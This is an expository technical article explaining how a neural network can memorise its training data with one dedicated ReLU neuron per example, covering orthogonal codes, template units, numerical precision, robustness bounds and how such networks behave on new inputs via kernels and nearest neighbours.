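# Memorising with one neuron per training example: how it works, what it costs and when it is feasible

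## What a one-neuron-per-example code is

A one-neuron-per-example code is a way for an artificial neural network to memorise its training data. Each training example has its own neuron, which is active for that example and inactive for every other example in the training set. The output layer then only has to map each neuron to the right answer. The network works like a lookup table with one row per example, so it needs more neurons as the training set grows.

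An artificial neural network turns a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a small picture, into an answer through many simple steps. The length of the list is the input dimension, d. A neuron, or unit, multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. The usual function in this subject is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The result is the unit's activation, and the unit is active, or "fires", when its activation is above zero.

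A hidden layer is a set of m units between the input and the output that all read the same input. The output layer takes a weighted sum of the m activations. Training adjusts all the weights and biases in small steps to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the network's answers on the N training examples are from the correct answers, called labels.

### A table with four rows

Suppose a network must learn the room numbers of four people. The input is a name in numerical form, and the label is a room. Names do not predict room numbers, so the network can only store the four pairs. Give it four hidden units, one per person:

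| Example | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Cleo | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Dov | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| *Output weight* | 7 | 2 | 9 | 4 | |

Each person's row lists the four hidden-unit activations that their input produces, and this list is the code for that example. The codes form the rows of the activation matrix H, which here is the 4 × 4 identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The output weights v are copies of the labels. When the input is Cleo, the output layer computes 0×7 + 0×2 + 1×9 + 0×4 = 9. For all four people at once, the calculation is Hv = v, because multiplying by the identity matrix leaves v unchanged. If each label were a list of numbers, each output weight would be a list too, and the lookup would work the same way.

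A code is one-hot if it has a single active unit, and a unit is dedicated if it is active for exactly one training example. A one-neuron-per-example code has both properties. One-hotness is a property of a row in the table and dedication is a property of a column, so a code can be one-hot without its active unit being dedicated. If Ada and Ben both activated only unit 1, both codes would be one-hot, but unit 1 would not be dedicated and the network would have to send both people to the same room.

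The entries in such a table are independent. If Cleo moves to room 6, changing the third output weight from 9 to 6 corrects her entry and leaves the other three answers alone. This follows from the codes being orthogonal, which means that the dot product of any two is zero. (The dot product of two lists multiplies them entry by entry and adds the results.) To see what orthogonality contributes, take a simple rule for filling in the output weights: multiply each example's code by its label and add up the results. If hⱼ is the code of example j and yⱼ its label, the rule sets v = Σ yⱼhⱼ. Reading out example i then gives

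hᵢ · v = yᵢ(hᵢ · hᵢ) + Σ yⱼ(hᵢ · hⱼ), where the sum runs over every j other than i.

The sum at the end is the unwanted contribution of the other stored examples, called interference or cross-talk. With orthogonal codes, this sum is zero whatever the labels are.

Now let unit 1 also fire for Ben, so that Ben's code is (1, 1, 0, 0). The same rule gives output weights of (9, 2, 9, 4), and Ada's answer is 9 instead of 7 because Ben's label adds 2. With weights of (7, −5, 9, 4), Ada's answer is 7, Ben's is 7 − 5 = 2, and all four answers are right again. So perfect recall doesn't require orthogonal codes. Any four codes will do if none is a weighted sum of the others, since suitable output weights then exist for every choice of labels. But the entries now depend on each other. If Ada moves to room 8 and the first weight changes to 8, Ben's answer changes to 3.

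Orthogonal codes are also easy to tell apart. The dot products of Cleo's code with the four codes in the table are 0, 0, 1 and 0. The margin, which is the gap between the correct match and the strongest wrong one, is 1 here. A larger margin allows more noise in the activations before one example is mistaken for another.

### Why orthogonal ReLU codes cannot share a unit

Two ReLU codes are orthogonal exactly when no unit is active in both. If a and b are the codes of two examples, their dot product is a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₘbₘ, with one term for each unit. A ReLU never outputs a negative number, so no term is negative, and the sum is zero only if every term is zero. This requires at least one of the two activations to be zero for each unit.

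Suppose N codes are mutually orthogonal and each has at least one active unit. No two of them share an active unit, so together they use at least N different units, and N cannot exceed m. When N equals m, every code must be one-hot and every unit dedicated, because a code with two active units would leave only m − 2 units for the other m − 1 codes. The activation matrix is then the identity, up to the numbering of the units and the strength with which each one fires.

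The ceiling of m holds with or without a ReLU, because an m-dimensional space has at most m mutually perpendicular directions. The ReLU is the reason the codes must be one-hot. If activations could be negative, four units could hold the codes (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1), which are mutually orthogonal even though every unit is active in every code. A ReLU would replace the negative entries with zeros, leaving the first unit active in all four codes and no pair orthogonal.

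The limit rises to m + 1 if one example has a code of all zeros and takes its label from the bias of the output layer. If there are more units than examples, an example may have several dedicated units, so its code need not be one-hot. The argument requires activations that never fall below zero, so it holds only approximately for networks that use smoother functions, such as the GELU, that dip slightly below zero. The limit applies only to orthogonal codes. Overlapping codes can also give exact answers, as the repaired version of Ben's entry showed, and with them a network can often fit more examples than it has units. The limit is therefore different from the network's memorisation capacity, which is the largest number of examples with arbitrary labels that a network of a given size can fit.

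One-hot codes are the extreme case of sparse codes, in which only a few units, k of the m, are active. *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (Bricken, 2025) likewise describes sparsity as only a small fraction of neurons being active at any time, and treats it as a feature shared by brains and artificial networks. An older distinction is between local codes, in which one unit stands for one item, and distributed codes, in which each item involves many units and each unit takes part in many items. A one-neuron-per-example code is a local code in which each item is a single training example.

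In a local code, a neuron can also stand for something broader than one training example. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models in which most weights were zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. The parts of these models that carried out a given task often contained neurons that corresponded to natural concepts. Such a neuron fires for every input in which the concept occurs, so it is local but not dedicated to one example. Making the connections between units sparse is also different from limiting how many units are active at once.

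### Memorisation and generalisation

A network generalises when it gives correct answers for new inputs from the same source as its training data. It memorises when it gets training examples right by storing information about them that does not help on other inputs. A network can only memorise the room numbers, but it can do either with other tasks, such as arithmetic. Google PAIR, a research group at Google, trained a tiny model to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 67, so that 40 + 50 gives 23. The researchers randomly split the 67 × 67 = 4,489 ordered pairs into a training set, which they used to adjust the model, and a test set, which they used only to check it. A lookup table of the training pairs would get all of those pairs right but have no entries for the test pairs. A network that computes the remainder would get all 4,489 pairs right without a table.

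Some methods fall between these two. A table that treats 40 + 50 and 50 + 40 as one entry is about half as long as a table that lists them separately, and it also gives the right answer for a pair that appeared in training only in the opposite order. It is still mostly a table, but it contains the general fact that order doesn't matter in addition. A network can also use different methods for different parts of what it learns. The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* describes models that learn the common structure of their data and also memorise the peculiarities of individual examples, sometimes without making their answers on new inputs worse.

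It is hard to tell from a correct answer alone whether a network has memorised an example. One test is to train some models with the example and others without it, then compare their average loss on it. Researchers call the difference counterfactual memorisation. It can be large for a page of random serial numbers, because only a model that has seen the page can predict it. It is small for a page that repeats one word, because almost any language model can continue the pattern. The test can miss memorised text that has near-duplicates. If the training data contain a hundred slightly different copies of a text, removing one changes the loss little, although the network may well have stored the text. In a pure one-neuron-per-example network without duplicates, leaving out an example also removes the neuron that would have held its label.

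### The lookup table as a theory of memorisation

Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) use this picture in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* to think about how real networks memorise. They open with a language model that can recite passages from its training text word for word, and first consider what they call a naive idea of how it might do so. The network could use one neuron to detect each sequence of tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads) and attach any continuation to the firing of that neuron. This is the same as the table of room numbers, with passages in place of names.

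Henighan and colleagues were interested in this because memorised examples fit badly into interpretability research, which tries to work out what the internal parts of a network compute. That research usually looks for features, meaning properties that many inputs share and that a network represents by a unit or by a direction in the space of activations. A memorised example, however, is identified by the properties it does not share with other inputs. Henighan and colleagues therefore extended the term "feature" to include a "single data point feature", which is present in only one training example, and contrasted it with a "generalizing feature". A dedicated unit represents a single data point feature.

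The same idea came up in a discussion of grokking, in which a network first memorises its training data and then, much later, suddenly begins to generalise. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022) examines a small network that went through this change while learning modular addition. A reader's comment on the post described a layer in which at most one unit is active at a time, the opposite extreme from the general method the network ended up using. The commenter argued that such a layer is just a key-value map, which returns a fixed value for each key. With N units it can fit any N examples perfectly, but it can only memorise. Allowing more units to be active at once would give the network ways to compress this map.

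The claim that such a layer can only memorise is slightly too strong, because having one active unit at a time doesn't mean having one unit per example. A layer with far fewer units than examples could assign each unit to a group of similar inputs and give the right answer for new members of the group. The layer can be described as a pure table when each unit is also dedicated to a single example, but even then the network's behaviour on new inputs depends on how narrowly each unit responds.

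Chris Olah, who co-wrote the paper by Henighan and colleagues, raised two objections to the simple version of the theory in an online discussion of that paper. One was that using neurons to represent single data points seemed incredibly inefficient to him, since a network that has started to overfit probably has a great many data points to memorise. The paper also calls the scheme "extremely inefficient". This is plausible, but inefficiency has to be measured against an alternative. Any network that memorises arbitrary labels must store the information they contain, whatever code it uses. The relevant comparison is how much more capacity a network needs when it stores them with dedicated units, and the answer can depend on whether one counts neurons, parameters or bits.

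Olah's other objection is that researchers do not seem to find neurons of this kind, which he thought would be obvious if they existed. This evidence is weaker than it looks when the dataset is large, because a neuron that fires for one example in a million will not fire in most samples that a researcher inspects. A random sample of 10,000 examples has a 1% chance of containing the right one, and otherwise the neuron looks like a dead unit that never fires. Failure to find dedicated neurons is much stronger evidence in a small dataset, where a researcher can run every training example through the network.

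Olah suggested that networks may store single examples in superposition, where a network represents more items than it has units by giving them overlapping (non-orthogonal) directions. Memorised passages seem well suited to this because a network never has to recognise two of them in the same place at once. Henighan and colleagues found such an arrangement in very small networks with little training data. If large networks do the same, both objections are much weaker against the general idea that networks store individual examples, though they still count against the idea that each example has its own neuron.

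It is largely a separate question whether a one-neuron-per-example code occurs in a network and how many resources it needs. A network with units to spare may learn a code that uses many of them, and training may fail to find a code that uses few. Most research addresses one question or the other. Both rest on the assumption, made without argument in the table of room numbers, that a single ReLU unit can respond to one example and stay at zero for all the rest.

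## How to build a neuron that responds to one example only

A single ReLU unit can respond to one training example and output zero for all the others if the inputs are distinct and have equal length. The simplest method is to use the example as the unit's weights. If the inputs differ in length, some examples may need two or three units working together.

### Using the example as a template

Scale every input to length 1, where the length is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The dot product of two such inputs is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they are identical and less than 1 otherwise. Now give unit i the weights wᵢ = xᵢ and the bias −θ. Its activation on an input x is

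hᵢ(x) = ReLU(xᵢ · x − θ).

The unit outputs 1 − θ on its own example, because xᵢ · xᵢ = 1. It outputs zero on another example xⱼ if the cosine between xᵢ and xⱼ is at most the threshold θ. Let c be the largest cosine between any two examples in the training set. All N units are dedicated if c ≤ θ < 1. Such a threshold always exists, because c is below 1 for every finite set of distinct inputs.

A unit of this kind is a template unit, because it compares the input with a stored copy of one example. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020), in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, use θ = 0.9 and multiply each activation by 10:

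f(x) = Σ 10yᵢ ReLU(xᵢ · x − 0.9).

When the input is xᵢ, the only active unit contributes 10yᵢ × 0.1 = yᵢ, which is the correct label. The unit-length inputs that activate a template unit form a cap on a sphere, centred on the example. The cap extends 26° from its centre with θ = 0.9 and 60° with θ = 0.5.

The inputs don't have to be orthogonal for this to work. Take three unit-length inputs in a plane, pointing at 0°, 40° and 90°, and set θ = 0.8:

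| Input | Cosine with 0° | Cosine with 40° | Cosine with 90° | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0.77 | 0 | (0.2, 0, 0) |
| 40° | 0.77 | 1 | 0.64 | (0, 0.2, 0) |
| 90° | 0 | 0.64 | 1 | (0, 0, 0.2) |

The threshold removes the overlap between the three inputs, so their codes are mutually orthogonal even though three directions in a plane cannot be. Making all the inputs orthogonal would only widen the margin, which is 1 − c for template units, from 0.23 in this example to 1.

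A high threshold has a similar effect even when the weights are random. Vershynin (2020), in *Memory Capacity of Neural Networks with Threshold and Rectified Linear Unit Activations*, sends inputs through such units, which fire only with a small probability p. If two inputs activated these units independently, the cosine between their codes would be about p, so sparser codes would be closer to orthogonal. Template units make the codes of the training examples exactly orthogonal.

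Random inputs in many dimensions leave a wide margin. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013) prove a limit law in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* which implies that the largest cosine between any two of N random directions is roughly √(4 ln N / d) when N and d are both large. For a million directions in 1,000 dimensions this gives 0.235, and the smaller terms in the law lower it to about 0.22. A threshold of 0.5 therefore works for every unit. Each unit outputs 0.5 on its own example, and its weighted sum minus the threshold is at most about −0.28 on any other.

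In two dimensions, the same number of examples leaves almost no margin. The closest two of a million random points on a circle are typically about 4 × 10⁻¹² radians apart, which makes 1 − c about 10⁻²³. A threshold between c and 1 exists mathematically, but ordinary computer arithmetic cannot represent it.

### Near-duplicates and precision

Near-duplicates cause the same problem in any number of dimensions. Suppose two photographs of the same scene have a cosine of 0.999. Their units then need thresholds of at least 0.999. With θ = 0.9995, each unit outputs only 0.0005 on its own example, so the output layer has to multiply this by 2,000 to restore the label, compared with 2 for a unit whose threshold is 0.5. Two unit-length inputs at distance δ have a margin of δ²/2, so halving the distance divides the margin by four. Only the units for near-duplicates need such high thresholds and large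 weights, because each unit can have its own threshold and output weight.

A large multiplier also magnifies rounding errors. Computers store most of a network's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps only a fixed number of binary digits. *Expressive Power of ReLU and Step Networks under Floating-Point Operations* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example (1/δ) × (1 + δ − 1). The exact answer is 1, but if δ is so small that the computer rounds 1 + δ to 1, the result is 0. A template unit for a near-duplicate does much the same calculation, because it subtracts a threshold close to 1 from a cosine close to 1 and then multiplies the small difference by a large weight.

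The number format limits how similar two examples can be before the unit can no longer tell them apart. The 32-bit format stores 23 binary digits after the leading 1, so numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart and a cosine of 0.999 stays distinct from 1. The bfloat16 format, which is common in machine learning, stores only 7 digits after the leading 1. Its largest number below 1 is about 0.996, so 0.999 rounds to 1 and the unit cannot distinguish the two photographs.

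Memorisation is still possible with rounding. Park and colleagues proved that ReLU networks using only floating-point operations can memorise N examples with a number of parameters proportional to N, if the input dimension is fixed and the inputs meet a mild condition. Small gaps also need not make a deep network much larger. *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* (Yang and Yang, 2026) describes a construction whose size depends on the smallest distance δ only through log(1/δ).

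Different weights can also increase the gap between the two photographs' weighted sums. A unit-length weight vector that points from one photograph towards the other separates the sums by the full distance δ, about 0.045, instead of 0.001. But this direction leaves out what the photographs have in common, which is what distinguishes them from everything else. The photograph it points towards has a projection of only 0.022 on it. In 1,000 dimensions, about a quarter of random inputs would have a larger projection and would also activate the unit. Good weights for a near-duplicate have to balance separating it from the other photograph against separating it from unrelated inputs.

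### Inputs that one unit cannot isolate

A template unit can fail when inputs differ in length, even if they are far apart. For example, (1, 0) has a dot product of 1 with itself but 3 with (3, 1), so a unit with (1, 0) as its template responds more strongly to (3, 1). Using weights (−1, 0) and bias 2 instead solves the problem in this case, because the unit then outputs 1 for (1, 0) and zero for (3, 1).

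For some examples, no weights make a neuron respond to that example only. One is the centre of a square, (0, 0), when the other examples are the corners, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The centre is the average of the corners, so the neuron's weighted sum at the centre, including the bias, is the average of its sums at the corners. If the neuron outputs zero at all four corners, none of those sums is positive, so their average isn't positive either, and the neuron also outputs zero at the centre.

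The same argument applies to any example inside the convex hull of the others, which is the set of all their weighted averages with non-negative weights. An example outside this hull can have its own unit, because some flat boundary separates it from the rest. On a line, only the two end points lie outside the hull of the others. Unit-length inputs never cause this problem because they lie on a sphere, where every point is outside the hull of the others.

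Scaling all inputs to the same length prevents the failure but makes two inputs identical if they differ only in length, such as a bright and a dim copy of one picture. Appending the number √(R² − |x|²) to each input x instead, where R is at least the length of the longest input, puts all the inputs on a sphere of radius R and keeps them distinct. In the square, with R = √2, the centre becomes (0, 0, √2) and the corners get a third coordinate of 0, so a single unit can isolate the centre.

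Random points in many dimensions rarely need this correction. Gorban and Tyukin (2017) showed in *Stochastic Separation Theorems* that if 2.7 million random points are spread evenly through a ball of radius 1 in 100 dimensions, the probability that none lies in the hull of the others is above 0.99. Almost all the volume of such a ball is near its surface, so the points nearly lie on a sphere. If each neuron's weights are its example scaled to length 1, the same threshold of 0.71 isolates every point. These results depend on the points being spread out in all 100 dimensions. Data that fall into tight clusters or vary in only a few directions can have many examples inside the hull of the others.

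An example inside the hull needs a bump, which is a response that rises and then falls again along some direction. Choose a direction u, and let z be the distance along u from the example's projection to the projection of the input: z = u · x − u · xᵢ. If g is no larger than the distance to the nearest other projection, three ReLUs make the bump:

[ReLU(z + g) − 2 ReLU(z) + ReLU(z − g)] / g.

This equals 1 at z = 0, falls in a straight line to zero at z = g and z = −g, and stays at zero beyond those points because the three rising lines cancel. For the square, u = (1, 0) and g = 1 work. The centre has z = 0 and gives 1, while the corners have z = 1 or −1 and give 0. The diagonal direction would fail because two of the corners have the same projection on it as the centre.

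The first layer needs only two ReLUs if a third in the next layer removes negative values, as in ReLU(ReLU(z + g) − 2 ReLU(z)) / g. In both versions the first-layer units fire for every input on one side of a boundary, so none of them is dedicated to one example. In the two-layer version, the second-layer unit is dedicated. Gorban and Tyukin instead combine two units whose boundaries are at right angles. If the first boundary fails to exclude up to d − 1 of the other examples, the second can usually exclude those, and the network accepts an input only if it passes both tests.

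Narrow bumps need large weights. *Network size and weights size for memorization with two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Eldan and colleagues, 2020) builds each bump from four ReLUs, and each bump covers a thin slab of space around d examples. The paper defines a network's total weight as the sum, over all units, of the size of the unit's input weights and bias multiplied by the size of its output weight. On random data the slab network has a total weight of at least about N²/√d, because other examples often lie very close to the slab. For a million examples (N) in 1,000 dimensions (d), that is about 3 × 10¹⁰. A template network with θ = 0.5 and labels of 1 and −1 has a total weight of about 2.2 million on the same data, though it uses far more units.

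### One direction shared by all units

A template unit stores all d numbers of its example, but memorisation doesn't require this. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) gives a network with one hidden layer of N ReLUs and only 2N + d weights that fits any labels on N distinct inputs. All units share one direction a, which takes d weights, and each example adds a threshold and an output weight. Dirksen, Finke and Genzel note in *Memorization With Neural Nets* that this construction assumes only that the inputs are distinct, so it also works for points inside the convex hull of the others.

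We first project every example onto a random direction a, which gives one number pᵢ = a · xᵢ per example. Two distinct examples get the same number only if a is perpendicular to the difference between them. This almost never happens when a is random, so the N projections are distinct. We then number the examples in increasing order of projection and choose thresholds that alternate with the projections: b₁ < p₁ < b₂ < p₂ < … < b_N < p_N. Unit j computes ReLU(a · x − bⱼ), so example i activates only units 1 to i.

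Suppose the four people from the room-number table have projections 1, 2, 3 and 4. For round numbers, place each threshold exactly at the previous projection, which works equally well, so that the thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and 3:

| Example | Projection | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Ben | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Cleo | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
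| Dov | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| *Output weight* | | 7 | −12 | 12 | −12 | |

The activation matrix H is lower triangular, with zeros above the diagonal and positive numbers on it, so it is invertible and Hv = y has a solution for any labels y. We can solve for v one row at a time, starting from the top. Ada's row gives v₁ = 7. Ben's gives 2 × 7 + v₂ = 2, so v₂ = −12. Cleo's gives 3 × 7 − 2 × 12 + v₃ = 9, so v₃ = 12, and Dov's then gives v₄ = −12. As a function of the projection, the output is a zigzag line through the four labels, and each output weight is the change of slope at one threshold.

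These codes are nested, so the units active for Ada are also active for Ben, and so on up to Dov, who activates all four. With a million examples, the average code has half a million active units. The codes are far from orthogonal, with a cosine of 0.98 between Cleo's and Dov's. If Cleo moves to room 6, the third output weight must change from 12 to 9, and the fourth must change from −12 to −6 to keep Dov's answer correct.

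A second layer can turn the nested codes into one-hot codes. For Ben, the combination (unit 2) − 2 × (unit 3) + (unit 4) is 1, and for the other three people it is 0. This is the three-ReLU bump again, built from units that the neighbouring examples also use. With this extra layer, which needs only a few connections per unit, the network can produce one-hot codes without d separate weights for every example.

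Using fewer weights in this way requires more numerical precision. If N projections fall at random between 0 and 1, the average gap between neighbours is about 1/N, but the smallest gap is about 1/N², because any of the roughly N²/2 pairs of examples could be the closest. Cai and colleagues show that, as N grows, the distribution of N² times the smallest gap approaches an exponential distribution with mean 1. For a million examples, the smallest gap is therefore around 10⁻¹². Zhang and colleagues show that the smallest eigenvalue of H equals the smallest distance between a projection and the threshold just below it, which cannot exceed the gap between the two neighbouring projections. If the two closest examples have labels that differ by 1, the zigzag must have a slope of about 10¹² between them.

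The 32-bit format cannot keep a million such projections distinct. By a simple counting estimate, about 20,000 pairs of examples would round to the same projection. The 64-bit format has 52 binary digits after the leading 1 and can represent the smallest gap, but only to about four significant digits. Multiplying a by a large number doesn't help, because floating-point rounding errors grow in proportion to the numbers. For comparison, a million random template units in 1,000 dimensions have a margin of 0.78, but they store a billion input weights, while the shared direction needs 1,000.

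### Robustness to small changes in the input

A template network gives exact answers on the training inputs, but its output fades as an input moves away from them. A second unit with the same weights and a higher threshold can keep it constant over a small region. For the million random directions with c = 0.22, use

[ReLU(xᵢ · x − 0.5) − ReLU(xᵢ · x − 0.72)] / 0.22,

which equals 1 whenever xᵢ · x is at least 0.72. Moving an input by a distance of 0.28 changes its dot product with any unit-length template by at most 0.28. The example's own dot product therefore stays at or above 0.72, while those with other templates stay at or below 0.22 + 0.28 = 0.5. Within that distance of every training example, the network gives exactly the right label.

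*The Cost of Robustness* (Kim, Moon and Yun, 2025) studies how many parameters this kind of guarantee needs for an arbitrary dataset. The network must give the right label everywhere within a distance μ of each training example. μ cannot exceed ε, half the smallest distance between two examples with different labels, because the regions around those two would overlap. The difficulty depends only on the robustness ratio ρ = μ/ε, because rescaling the data changes both distances by the same factor. The pair of template units above reaches a ratio of about 0.45. For two near-duplicates with a cosine of 0.999 and different labels, no pair of template units can exceed 0.022.

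Kim and colleagues' upper bounds on the number of parameters that suffice for every dataset depend on ρ in three ways. The table omits logarithmic factors and the d weights that connect the inputs.

| Range of ρ | Sufficient number of parameters | Range for N = 10⁶, d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1/(5N√d) | √N | Up to 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1/(5N√d) to 1/(5√d) | N d^(1/4) ρ^(1/2) | 6 × 10⁻⁹ to 0.006 |
| 1/(5√d) to 1 | N d² ρ⁴ | 0.006 to 1 |

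The first row matches the number needed for memorisation without any robustness, so very small amounts of robustness do not increase that number. In the middle range, the networks may give wrong answers on an arbitrarily small fraction of each region. The last bound is larger than the number of weights in the template pairs at ρ = 0.45. The two are consistent because the template pairs rely on the wide spacing of random directions, while the bound also covers datasets with near-duplicates.

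Robustness also limits how far a network can compress its input. Kim and colleagues prove that for some datasets the first hidden layer must have at least ρ² × min(N − 1, d) units. Their simplest dataset has one label for the origin and another for the d points one unit along each coordinate axis. A first layer with m units cannot detect changes in at least d − m directions, and one of the d points always lies within √(m/d) of the space of undetectable changes. If ρ were larger than √(m/d), the network would have to give different labels to two inputs that produce the same activations. So m must be at least ρ²d, which is 250 units when d = 1,000 and ρ = 0.5.

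The argument depends on the number of different directions in the first layer, so adding units along a shared direction doesn't help. On this dataset, the network with 2N + d weights can't exceed a ratio of √(1/d), or 0.03 in 1,000 dimensions, however many units it has. The network is far more fragile with a million random projections, because a change of about 10⁻¹² along a can move an input from one example's projection to its neighbour's.

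The lower bound of ρ²d units does not grow with the number of examples, N, once N exceeds d. For networks with a single hidden layer, Bubeck and colleagues conjecture that robustness requires more units as N grows. They measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that causes it. Their conjecture, the law of robustness, is that any such network with m units that fits random labels on N random inputs has a Lipschitz constant of at least about √(N/m). About N/d units are enough to fit the labels, but if the conjecture holds, the constant is then at least about √d, and keeping it from growing with d takes about N units, one for each example.

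Bubeck and colleagues also trained networks on random data and recorded each network's steepest slope at randomly drawn points. This slope stayed roughly constant as d increased when m = N, and grew roughly in proportion to √d when m = 10N/d. In *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, Shmalo (2026) proved the law for ReLU networks up to a logarithmic factor. Each ReLU puts a kink in the output along a flat boundary, and units with other boundaries can't cancel the kink everywhere along that boundary. A smooth network can therefore have only gentle kinks, however large its individual weights are.

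Template units come close to this limit. Shmalo gives each example two ReLUs, with thresholds of 0.75 and 1, and obtains a Lipschitz constant below 5 for labels between −1 and 1, provided no two examples have a cosine above 1/8. The second ReLU never fires on unit-length inputs, so N template units compute the same function on those inputs. No one yet knows whether networks with far fewer than N units can be as smooth as the law allows. The law does not hold for deeper networks with unrestricted weights, because a second hidden layer allows a much smoother fit with the same number of parameters.

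## What such a network says about new inputs

A network whose units fire only for their own training examples returns its output bias for every new input, because no unit is active. Eve is not among the four people in the room-number table, so her name activates none of the four units, and a network with an output bias of zero outputs room 0 for her. A bias of 5.5, the average label, would be a more sensible default, but the output weights would then have to be 1.5, −3.5, 3.5 and −1.5 to keep the four stored answers right.

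Storing more examples barely increases coverage if each unit responds to only a narrow range of inputs. In 1,000 dimensions, a template unit with a threshold of 0.5 responds to about 10⁻⁶⁴ of the sphere of possible inputs, so a million such units cover at most 10⁻⁵⁸ of it.

Ponnath's *Instantaneously Trained Neural Networks* reviews a family of networks from the 1990s that add one hidden unit per training example. An early version did badly on new inputs, and its successor fixed this with a "radius of generalization", r. The inputs are lists of zeros and ones. In a later version, CC4, each hidden unit has a weight of 1 wherever its example has a 1, a weight of −1 wherever the example has a 0, and a bias of r + 1 minus the number of ones in the example. The unit's weighted sum, including the bias, is then r + 1 minus the number of positions where the input differs from the example, so the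 unit fires if at most r positions differ. With r = 0, the network is a lookup table. For inputs of 20 digits, raising r from 0 to 2 increases the number of inputs each unit responds to from 1 to 211, without adding any units.

### Widening the response

For numerical inputs, let K(xᵢ, x) be the response of unit i to an input x, and let aᵢ be its output weight. The network computes

f(x) = Σ aᵢ K(xᵢ, x).

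A function K that measures the similarity of two inputs in this way is called a kernel, though the technical definition also requires a positivity condition. If K depends only on the distance between the inputs, the units are radial basis functions. A common choice is the Gaussian, K = exp(−|x − xᵢ|² / 2s²), which equals 1 at the example xᵢ and falls off over a distance set by the width s. There is still one unit per example, but wide units also respond to other units' examples, so the codes overlap and the output weights must solve N equations, one per example. With Gaussians, these equations have a solution for any labels if the inputs are distinct.

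*Application of artificial neural networks for rigid lattice kinetic Monte Carlo studies* (2018) used this method to predict energy barriers for atoms moving on a copper surface. The software placed a unit on every data point, so the network always fit the training set perfectly. The software could solve the equations for about 3,000 barriers but not for the full set of 11.7 million, which would have required a matrix with 1.4 × 10¹⁴ entries.

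Take five examples on a line, at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, with labels 6, 9, 10, 9 and 6. The labels follow the rule y = 10 − (x − 3)², which the network does not know. All three networks below have five Gaussian units and fit all five labels exactly:

| Width s | Output weights | Prediction at 1.5 | Prediction at 2.5 | Prediction at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6, 9, 10, 9, 6 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0 |
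| 0.5 | 5.0, 7.2, 8.0, 7.2, 5.0 | 7.52 | 9.40 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 2.9, 4.0, 4.3, 4.0, 2.9 | 7.72 | 9.75 | 0.03 |
| *Rule* | | 7.75 | 9.75 | −15 |

The network with narrow units is a lookup table with a default of 0. The network with the widest units has the same number of units and the same training data, but it comes within 0.03 of the rule between the examples. Narrow units therefore prevent generalisation because they are inactive between examples, not because of how many there are. Widening them helps only near the data, and at x = 8 all three networks output their default.

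Units can generalise while remaining dedicated. A three-ReLU bump that falls to zero at the neighbouring examples gives the five points one-hot, orthogonal codes. Between two examples, both of their bumps are partly active and the network interpolates linearly between the labels, predicting 7.5 at 1.5 and 9.5 at 2.5. Something similar is possible in any number of dimensions if each unit's response reaches just as far as the nearest other training example. A new input from the same source is as likely as any of the other N − 1 training examples to be the closest to that unit's example, so it activates the unit with probability 1/N. With N units, a new input therefore activates one unit on average, although each unit is inactive on every training example but its own.

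The best width for a unit's response depends on the task. The textbook *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) sets each unit's width from the distance to neighbouring centres, which is 1 for the five points. *Task-dependent optimal representations for cerebellar learning* found a similar dependence in a model of the cerebellum. Sorting random patterns into categories worked best with fewer than 10% of the units active, while slowly varying functions needed much denser activity. *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body* considers a fly in which each odour activates only one of the roughly 2,000 Kenyon cells in its memory centre. The fly would miss an odour whenever that cell failed to respond, and would lose the overlap between codes that helps it recognise similar mixtures.

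### From kernels to nearest neighbours

Narrow units can also generalise if the network compares their activations with each other. Instead of adding up the responses, divide each one by their sum:

f(x) = Σ yᵢ K(xᵢ, x) / Σ K(xᵢ, x).

Statisticians call this weighted average of the labels the Nadaraya–Watson estimator. Ponnath describes a closely related design, the probabilistic neural network, as a normalised radial-basis network with one hidden unit per training example.

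The effect is large for the five points. With s = 0.1, an input at 2.3 gives the unit at 2 an activation of 0.011 and the unit at 3 an activation of about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. The plain sum is 0.1, but after the division the unit at 2 has almost all the weight and the prediction is 9.00. At x = 8 the network now predicts 6, the label of the last example, instead of 0. As the width shrinks further, all the weight goes to the closest training example, and the network becomes the 1-nearest-neighbour rule, which copies that example's label.

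A network that copies the label of the nearest training example also copies any error in that label. Suppose each label has two possible values and is independently wrong with probability p. With many examples, the nearest neighbour usually has the same true label as the new input. When it does, and test labels contain errors at the same rate, the prediction disagrees with the test label if exactly one of the two is wrong, which has probability 2p(1 − p). For p = 0.1 this is 18%, compared with 10% for a predictor that always gives the true label.

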